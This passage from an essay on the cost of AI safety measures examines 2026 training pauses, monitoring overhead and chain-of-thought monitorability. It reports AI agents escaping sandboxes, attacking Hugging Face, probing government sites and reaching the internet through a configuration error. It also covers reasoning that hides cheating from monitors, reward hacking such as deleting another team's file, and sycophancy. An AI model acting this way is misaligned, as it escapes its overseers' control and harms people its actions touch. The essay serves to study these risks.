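It is also unclear whether 20% is enough. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

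### Testing before release

Until 2026, safety work slowed developers mostly by delaying the release of finished models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. It said it had spent six of those months making the model safer and better aligned, with help from more than 50 outside experts who tried to make it misbehave. Some of the wait would have happened anyway, because the company also had to turn the model into a product.

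In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, much less time than it had given them for earlier models. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

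Some of the drop in testing time from months to days was probably a real fall in the alignment tax, since automated tests can run overnight and developers can reuse them on the next model. But testing also takes less time when a developer does it less thoroughly. A problem that takes a skilled person two months to find will not turn up in a week of testing unless the automated tests look for it.

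These delays mainly held back releases, but the pauses of 2026 interrupted training, so they could delay both the current model and the next. OpenAI says it can no longer leave most safety checks until just before release, because developing and testing a model internally becomes riskier as the model becomes more capable.

### OpenAI's summer slowdown

OpenAI's first slowdown had two causes. In July, its models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also thought Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. By the definition Muncaster quotes, a model is at this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general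 goal.

The slowdown happened in several steps:

- Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one.
- On 7 August, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.
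- For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring.
- On 18 August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. OpenAI wanted to run smaller experiments first, to see how the models behaved and gather more evidence that they were aligned.

Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety, and that the framework had committed the company to pausing if a model reached the Critical level. But the dates suggest that OpenAI had other reasons to pause as well. The two-week halt was over by 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August, at least three days before OpenAI announced that Astra might be at that level, although the company may have had early test results by then. OpenAI also told reporters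 that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

OpenAI says the stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment research. Greg Brockman said the company had also told a quarter of the engineers on its production systems to stop building new features and work on safety for a time, according to InternetUA's *A Dangerous Idea* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

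Customers may not have noticed the pause much at first. In the Chinese report *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, Liu (2026) says Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon and thought the pause would affect later ones. This makes sense if the models closest to release had already finished most of their training. Anyone judging the pause by that autumn's release dates would therefore have underestimated its effect.

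Liu also reports that online commenters suspect "paused for safety" might become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a failed run. OpenAI had commercial reasons not to pause, since its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter and some investors thought its revenue was rising too slowly. But a company with disappointed investors also has more reason to attribute a delay to safety.

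### A separate pause in September

OpenAI paused training in September, in a move separate from the August slowdown. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes it as the second halt in three months. OpenAI announced the pause on about 25 September, within hours of disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Altman and Brockman mentioned the pause in November when they called for limits on superintelligence.

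Reuters gives a more specific cause. That month, one of OpenAI's research models had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

Training resumed on 1 October after a halt of about six days, but OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October. Reuters does not say whether the large run that had been on hold in August restarted too.

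The pause was short, but ifeng's *After Anthropic, OpenAI Also Calls for the Brakes on AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, reports that it covered evaluation as well as training and that OpenAI said it put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. When training restarted, OpenAI barred the models from the internet. That restriction could slow development for longer than the pause did, because an agent that will later have to use live websites can practise only on copies or simulations.

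This pause is better supported by outside evidence than the August one. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. This shows that OpenAI used the time for real security work, though it doesn't prove that its models are now secure. The company expects to have to pause again.

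### Anthropic's six weeks

In August, Anthropic saw no need to pause as OpenAI had. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company believed its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Three months later, Anthropic announced a longer delay of its own.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It had decided that its next generation of models would need a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph of Dario Amodei's essay. Amodei says that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted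 the decision. According to Lotz, Anthropic will wait longer if it needs to.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, and six weeks is about 12% to 23% of a lead of that length.

Anthropic could lose less or more than six weeks of progress. Its researchers can use the time to prepare better data or a more efficient design, and it can use its chips for other work, such as further training of existing models. But RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could slow the company long after pretraining begins. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research adds more delay.

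### Converting computing costs into time

A 20% increase in computing and a six-week delay are hard to compare directly, but the extra computing can be roughly converted into a delay. AI gets cheaper over time, so a developer that can't afford the overhead today can wait until the system with safeguards costs what the system without them costs now.

Suppose a task costs *C* today and the cost falls by a factor of *F* each year. After *t* years, the task costs *C*/*F*ᵗ, and with an overhead of *o* it costs *C*(1 + *o*)/*F*ᵗ. This equals *C* when *F*ᵗ = 1 + *o*, which gives:

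*t* = ln(1 + *o*) / ln(*F*)

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. With OpenAI's 20% overhead, *t* is 0.182 / 2.565 = 0.071 years, or about 26 days. The last column below shows the results if costs fall only threefold a year.

| Overhead | Delay if costs fall 13-fold a year | Delay if costs fall threefold a year |
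|---|---|---|
| 1% (Anthropic's 2026 filters) | 1.4 days | 3 days |
| 20% (OpenAI's monitoring) | 26 days | 61 days |
| 23.7% (Anthropic's 2025 filters) | 30 days | 71 days |
| 100% (running cost doubles) | 99 days | 230 days |
| 200% (running cost triples) | 156 days | 1 year |

The same formula can convert a delay into an equivalent overhead. At a 13-fold annual fall, a six-week delay is equivalent to an overhead of about 34%, a two-week delay to 10%, and six days to 4%. By this measure, Anthropic's delay had a somewhat larger overhead than OpenAI's monitoring, which had a larger overhead than either of OpenAI's dated pauses.

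A constant overhead puts a developer behind by a fixed amount. If monitoring always adds a 20% overhead, the developer stays 26 days behind where it would have been. If the overhead rises to 40%, the gap grows to 48 days. Repeated pauses, however, add up. A company that stopped for six weeks before every new model, and made up none of the time, would be 18 weeks behind after three models.

All of this assumes that costs keep falling at the same rate, that they fall equally fast for the safeguards and the model, and that money is what limits the developer. The last assumption is the weakest, because if a company already uses every chip it can get, monitoring takes chips away from training. Suppose Larch's successor needs 100 days of reinforcement learning, and producing the model's answers takes 60% of the computing. If monitoring those answers takes 20% as much computing as producing them,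 it would add 12 days to the run, and the next model would be delayed in the same way.

Epoch's figure also measures how quickly an existing level of ability gets cheaper. The cost of training the world's most capable model may not fall at that rate, or at all. The 26 days is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a customer would wait for a monitored system to cost what an unmonitored one does today, but a much rougher guide to how far monitoring sets back a company building the most capable models.

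### Which of these costs come from alignment

Many of these measures protect against criminals or thieves as well as misaligned models. One way to separate the costs of guarding against misalignment from the rest is to ask whether a developer would still need a measure if its model always did exactly what the developer intended.

| Measure | Cost | Would a perfectly aligned model still need it? |
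|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters | 23.7% more computing, later about 1% | Yes, unless the model reliably recognised and refused misuse by itself |
| OpenAI's monitoring of agents | About 20% of the computing monitored | Mostly no |
| OpenAI's August halt to reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Mostly no |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Still on hold on 18 August | No, as far as OpenAI was waiting for evidence of alignment |
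| OpenAI's September pause | About six days | Mostly no |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least six weeks | Yes for protecting the weights, no for improving alignment |

OpenAI's monitoring and its two pauses would mostly have been unnecessary if its models were well behaved. Some protection would still be needed because an outsider could attack the systems that a well-behaved model uses. OpenAI's stronger isolation, for instance, also covers software that an attacker could take over while it processes a model's output. But much of the work was meant to keep the company's own models from reaching places they weren't supposed to go.

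The word "security" can be misleading here because it covers both protecting a model's weights from theft and confining the model in a sandbox. A developer needs more protection against theft as its model becomes more capable, however well aligned the model is. It needs a sandbox mainly because it doesn't trust the model.

OpenAI lost time in August and September largely because it had models it could not safely leave alone with a computer. Better alignment would have reduced the delay, so some of what looks like an alignment tax comes from working with models that aren't aligned well enough. This also gives some support to AE Studio's view that companies have a commercial reason to align their models, at least when the misbehaviour is visible enough to stop work.

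Amodei gives weight security and alignment as joint reasons for Anthropic's six-week delay. The two kinds of work can go on at the same time, so the delay can't be neatly divided between them. Improving alignment may have added nothing, if security alone needed six weeks, or it may account for the whole delay, if alignment alone needed that long.

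## What it costs to keep a model's reasoning readable

Filters and monitors add to the cost of a model that a developer has already designed, but keeping the model's reasoning readable can restrict the design itself. A developer may have to reject a training method or internal structure that would make the model more capable, because people could no longer follow what the model was doing. If safety and capability do conflict, they are likely to conflict in these design choices.

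OpenAI relies heavily on reading the chain of thought, which Pachocki calls its "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work.

### Rewarding each step

Outcome supervision rewards a model for reaching the right answer, while process supervision rewards each correct step of its reasoning. A student who makes two mistakes that cancel out would get full marks under outcome supervision, but not under process supervision.

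*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared two reward models, one trained on final answers alone and the other on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. A version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, and each reward model chose the one it scored highest.

The second reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities, so one bad step can give the whole solution a low score. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.98 at every step scores 0.82, but if one step drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

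Process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision. Its reward model chose a correct solution to 78.2% of the problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, because it rewarded reasoning that people endorsed and also got better results.

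The labels still added work to development, because people had to judge the steps, whereas a computer can check final answers. The reward model only chose among finished solutions. The experiment didn't include the harder test of using it to train the model that wrote them.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported excellent results from doing the opposite. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the company trained by rewarding correct answers and a required layout, whatever the reasoning in between. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the training program scored each attempt like this:

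*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Here *r* is the attempt's own reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The right attempts each score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes everything in the right attempts more likely, including any unsound steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

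DeepSeek avoided using a reward model to judge either steps or answers in reasoning tasks because it had found that large-scale training led to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Retraining the reward model to fix this takes more computing. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which includes a case study of the project, reports that DeepSeek also had trouble with process supervision because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

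Having people judge the steps instead would have been impractical. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts, and OpenAI's data had roughly 11 labels per solution. At that rate, people would have had to supply about 57 million labels, 71 times as many as OpenAI collected.

The two results are compatible because a reward model can be good at choosing among existing solutions but fail when a model has millions of training attempts in which to find its mistakes. As developers moved to large-scale reinforcement learning, process supervision largely stopped providing a benefit without a tradeoff, less than two years after OpenAI had reported one. Pachocki says OpenAI's first convincing results from scaling reasoning models came in mid-2023, only months after *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

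Whether a safety method has a negative alignment tax therefore depends on the alternatives available at the time. A method can become a competitive disadvantage simply because developers find a better way to train models. This doesn't have to happen to every method. DeepSeek still used models of human preference to make R1, the successor to R1-Zero, more helpful in general conversation. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because training with them for longer risked reward hacking.

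### Leaving the chain of thought alone

Outcome supervision has its own safety advantage, because a model whose reasoning is never graded in training has no direct incentive to make that reasoning look good. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, adds that today's models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before producing each fragment of text, so a longer calculation has to continue through what the model has already written.

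The monitorability tax is the capability a developer gives up, or the extra computing it uses, to keep a model easy to monitor. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They found that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks much more reliably by reading its chain of thought than by looking only at its actions.

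Baker and colleagues then penalised the stronger model whenever its reasoning revealed cheating. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With too much, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer reliably revealed this. Since developers can't easily tell when they have gone too far, Baker and colleagues suggested that they might have to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Developers would then give up the improvement that a small, safe amount of such training would have brought.

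Developers also give up some convenience. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI has committed not to train its frontier models' reasoning directly, even to make it shorter, more readable or more consistent in style. Shorter reasoning could save a lot of money. Suppose reasoning accounts for 80% of the computing that Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, uses to answer a question. If training could halve the reasoning, forgoing that training would make each answer cost 67% more than necessary.

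This part of the tax may be avoidable. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested three ways of training small open models to reason more briefly. The shorter reasoning was usually a less faithful guide to how the model reached its answer, but monitors could mostly still use it to predict the behaviour they were looking for. Where monitorability fell, it fell further the more the training had shortened the reasoning. The models had only 4 to 8 billion weights, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

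DeepSeek's efforts to make R1's reasoning easier to read slightly reduced the model's performance. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the proportion of words in the right language. The reward acted directly on the reasoning, which DeepSeek also graded separately for harmful content. Training a chain of thought this way can make it more pleasant to read but less informative.

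OpenAI's rule also led the company to hide the chain of thought in o1-preview, its first released reasoning model, so that it would not come under pressure to tidy up what customers saw. Hiding the reasoning was partly a sacrifice, but it also made it harder for competitors to copy the model by training on its output.

The rule of leaving the chain of thought alone is getting harder to follow. Pachocki says that agents now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper he co-wrote, warns that even grading only final answers can affect the reasoning, because many of the same weights produce both. But it says that process supervision, which grades the reasoning itself, might make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose answers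 are hard to evaluate. Leaving the chain of thought alone could mean giving up a useful alignment method as well as some capability.

Developers might instead train models to be monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds a final stage of training for this purpose. That stage largely restored monitorability in models where earlier training had damaged it, and improved it on three safety benchmarks in models where it was undamaged. If the method works on frontier models without reducing their capabilities, developers could add a short stage of training instead of avoiding training on the reasoning.

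### Running a smaller model for longer

A developer can also accept the tax when it chooses which model to run. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports an experiment with a family of models, the largest of which was pretrained with about 100 times as much compute as the smallest. The researchers trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, varied how long each model reasoned, and compared monitorability at equal levels of capability.

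The monitorability score, called G-mean², measures how well a monitor detects a property such as cheating. For cheating, it multiplies the share of cheating cases that the monitor flags by the share of honest cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating but wrongly flags 20% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing. If the developer instead used that extra computing to let the larger model reason for longer, the larger model would be slightly more capable but much harder to monitor. OpenAI calls both the extra computing and the small loss of capability a "monitorability tax".

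Suppose Larch uses 100 units of computing per fragment of text and answers a question in 1,000 fragments. A smaller version uses 10 units per fragment but needs 20,000 fragments. The smaller model uses twice as much computing in total, so by the conversion in the previous section, its developer would wait about 99 days for its cost to fall to what Larch costs today. Customers might also have to wait longer for each answer, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out.

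A developer could reduce this loss of ability by using the smaller model only for tasks where undetected misbehaviour would be dangerous. That would work badly if those tasks were also the ones that most needed the larger model.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model didn't fit the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the smaller model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. The experiment is good evidence that in 2025 developers could choose a more monitorable model with a modest sacrifice, but weaker evidence of how large that sacrifice would be elsewhere.

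### Better models need to write less

The same study found that two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs had not meaningfully reduced monitorability, though it warned that much larger runs might. The outlook was worse in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published eleven months later. It examined two abilities that roughly indicate how hard a model is to monitor. Better pretraining and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what their written reasoning looks like. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

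The UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

This conflict is more serious than the earlier ones because pretraining is one of the main sources of capability. A developer can still build a better model without grading its reasoning, but it can't easily stay at the frontier without better pretraining.

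The finding also affects OpenAI's proposal to limit models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with better perplexity can reliably do more without writing down their reasoning. A perplexity limit might therefore slow the loss of monitorability, even though it misses the capabilities that come from reinforcement learning. It would be less effective against a design change that let a model do more unwritten reasoning at the same perplexity.

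One such design is recurrent depth, which passes the same text through part of the model several times before the model writes anything. If Larch has 100 layers, sending the text through 50 of them a second time gives each fragment 150 layers' worth of calculation without adding any weights. Larch can then solve harder problems without writing down its reasoning.

OpenAI reportedly used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Pachocki replied that the depth of calculation in OpenAI's frontier models was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitorability was declining for reasons other than the models' design. The essay accepts that OpenAI used only a little recurrent depth, but doubts that it had so little effect on monitorability, which fell more than earlier trends suggested.

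### Two designs that are easier to follow

Other researchers have tried to make the model itself easier to understand, so that people depend less on what it writes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which nearly all the weights were zero. In an ordinary model, each unit connects to many others, which makes it hard to trace why the model did something. With most connections gone, the researchers could find small groups of units responsible for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text in a program. These groups were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

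A weight-sparse model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Even if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, a developer would have to wait 1.8 to 2.7 years to make up the difference. If it falls only threefold a year, the wait would be 4.2 to 6.3 years. Waiting might not be enough, because the researchers hadn't found a way to make the models much larger while keeping them easy to interpret. The method is more useful for studying how models work than for building competitive ones.

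Google DeepMind's MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar et al., 2025), changes a model's training instead of its structure. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards early actions for the results they eventually produce, so a model can learn to prepare for cheating several steps ahead. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer thinks it is. The overseer can consider the future, but later success does not affect the reward for earlier actions.

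In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while the quality of its programs fell. Training with MONA prevented this. The model earned less reward but wrote better programs, so the safety method improved performance on the task people wanted done instead of reducing it.

An agent trained with MONA can miss a good plan if the plan looks bad to the overseer. Suppose Larch could finish a month-long project faster by spending the first week reorganising the files. With ordinary training, Larch could learn to do this from the eventual result, but under MONA it would learn this only if the overseer recognised that the reorganisation was worthwhile. The experiments used short tasks and a simple grid game, so they don't show how much performance an agent would lose on long projects.

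### Which costs could decide a competition

| Choice | What the developer gives up | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding one language in the reasoning (DeepSeek) | Some performance | Slight |
| Leaving the chain of thought untrained | Shorter reasoning and some better behaviour | No overall figure |
| Running a smaller model for longer | Some capability, computing and perhaps speed | Small loss of capability in OpenAI's tests |
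| Limiting recurrent depth | Performance from more unwritten reasoning | No published figure |
| MONA | Good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't recognise | Negative in the programming test, unknown for long projects |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Computing | About 100 to 1,000 times as much |

Weight-sparse transformers are by far the most expensive method measured, but they are unlikely to decide a competition because no developer would try to compete with a model that cost even 100 times as much as its rivals' models. OpenAI has tried to leave the chain of thought untrained since its first reasoning models and has stayed at the frontier, so a developer can evidently do this and remain competitive.

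Limiting unwritten reasoning by keeping depth low is more likely to put a developer at a disadvantage. If greater depth made models substantially better, a developer that held back would fall behind less careful rivals on almost every kind of task. Customers would notice the rivals' better answers but might not notice that their models had become harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that under these conditions, developers are unlikely to keep depth low for long without a shared commitment or a rule.

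*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki has warned against this kind of race. OpenAI has said it won't let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

A developer that gave up monitorability might not keep the advantage it gained. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, expects monitoring to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, because the same degree of misalignment is more dangerous in a more capable model. A company that can't tell what its agents are doing may have to restrict them or repeatedly stop training, as OpenAI did in 2026. Monitorability would then be worth keeping even for a company that cared only about speed, provided the misbehaviour became visible before it did irreversible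 damage.

MONA could matter just as much if the most valuable agents need strategies that people can't recognise as good in advance. On shorter tasks, where ordinary training mostly teaches a model to cheat, a developer using MONA might do better than its rivals.

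## Are more capable models better aligned?

If models became better aligned just by becoming more capable, slowing development would gain little and might delay the improvement. Jan Leike and Adrià Garriga-Alonso both observe that recent models behave better than earlier ones. But recent models are more capable, and their developers have also had longer to work on alignment, so a trend over time can't separate the two explanations. Comparing many models of different abilities gives better evidence of whether capability itself improves alignment.

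### Safety benchmarks that measure ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made one of the first large comparisons in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. If so, a developer could train a bigger model, get a better safety score and advertise it as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. They used this sum as each model's capability score, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores.

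Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Without ties, the formula for this measure, Spearman's correlation, is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five versions of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, rank the same on safety as on capability except that the two weakest swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. If the safety ranking reverses the capability ranking, the correlation is −100%.

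Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. In the table below, a positive number means that more capable models did better on safety.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
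| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resisting attempts to trick the model into causing harm (three benchmarks) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Avoiding power-seeking in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −46.1% |
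| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −81.1% to −87.5% |

GPQA is on the list because researchers used it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do, but it only tests whether a model can answer hard science questions.

More capable models were better at recognising what was right, but they flattered their users more and did slightly worse in the adventure games. The result on weapons is almost true by definition, because a model that knows more about biology will usually know more about dangerous biology.

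The choice of measure can decide the answer even for a single property. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower scores are better. If Larch is always 80% sure and right 80% of the time, it scores 0 + 0.16. A successor that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time scores 0 + 0.0475. The successor scores much better, although both models judge their own reliability perfectly. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first part correlated 20.1%.

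These correlations don't show what caused what, because the companies that build the largest models may also do the most safety training. The models of 2024 also did little work as agents, so the benchmarks missed much of the misbehaviour that worries people now. But the comparison is good evidence that safety isn't a single quantity that rises with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers can leave the problems that larger models will solve anyway and work on the ones that will remain or get worse.

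### Which models cheat

Measuring reward hacking comes closer to measuring alignment in the full sense than most of those benchmarks do. A model reward hacks when it scores well on a task's measure without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

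Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports several figures that are not on the tracker's front page.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
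| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

This seems to support the optimists. The most capable models are near the top of the table, and Google and Anthropic have newer models that cheat much less than their older ones.

The pattern is weaker among the leading models. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) rates the two models roughly level on its overall capability index and Fable ahead on tasks from Epoch's own work, yet Fable cheated about five times as often as Astra. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable completed about twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard as Opus 5.5, but Gray Swan found that the two cheated equally often. Small differences may also be due to chance, since the plausible range for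 Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The rankings also change with the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear link between capability and cheating when it gave models hacking exercises with strict rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any out-of-scope or forbidden action as cheating. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. With 475 runs each, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training, including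 alignment training, strongly affect how much it cheats.

Cheating rates may change quickly between models from the same company. The news site Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before. Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker. The tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but capability alone would be hard-pressed to explain a change this large, since other companies' capable models cheat more.

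A lower rate of cheating also doesn't guarantee less harm. Suppose Larch cheats in 10% of its runs and the damage costs $100 to repair each time. Its successor cheats in only 2% of runs, but people trust it with more important systems, so the damage costs $2,000 each time. The average cost per run rises from $10 to $40. AISI makes a similar point and adds that more capable models may cheat in ways harder to detect.

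### Bigger models and later training

The amount and aims of training can make a model more or less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models with 3 billion to 235 billion weights. It measured how often attackers could get harmful answers, so its results are more about misuse than about models with unintended goals.

Researchers found no consistent relationship between model size and safety. Google's larger Gemma models were safer than its smaller ones, but in four other families, including Llama and Qwen, safety got worse as the models grew. Several companies' newer models were much safer than their predecessors, but some other models from 2025 were less safe than a small Llama model released more than a year earlier.

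Training that improved reasoning often weakened models' safeguards. Models specialised for reasoning were generally easier to attack than versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, had a similar effect. After Llama-3.1-70B was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of one kind of attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6%.

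Reasoning does not necessarily make models less safe. The three safest models in the comparison all reason before answering, and reasoning sometimes helped a model recover after it had begun to comply with a harmful request. Li and colleagues conclude that developers need to treat safety as a goal at every stage of training. A model can become more capable and less safe in the same step, as Llama did, but it can improve in both if its developer trains for both.

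### How cheating spread to other behaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) that cheating on programming tests can affect the rest of a model's behaviour. They taught a model about several ways to cheat on such tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were open to this cheating.

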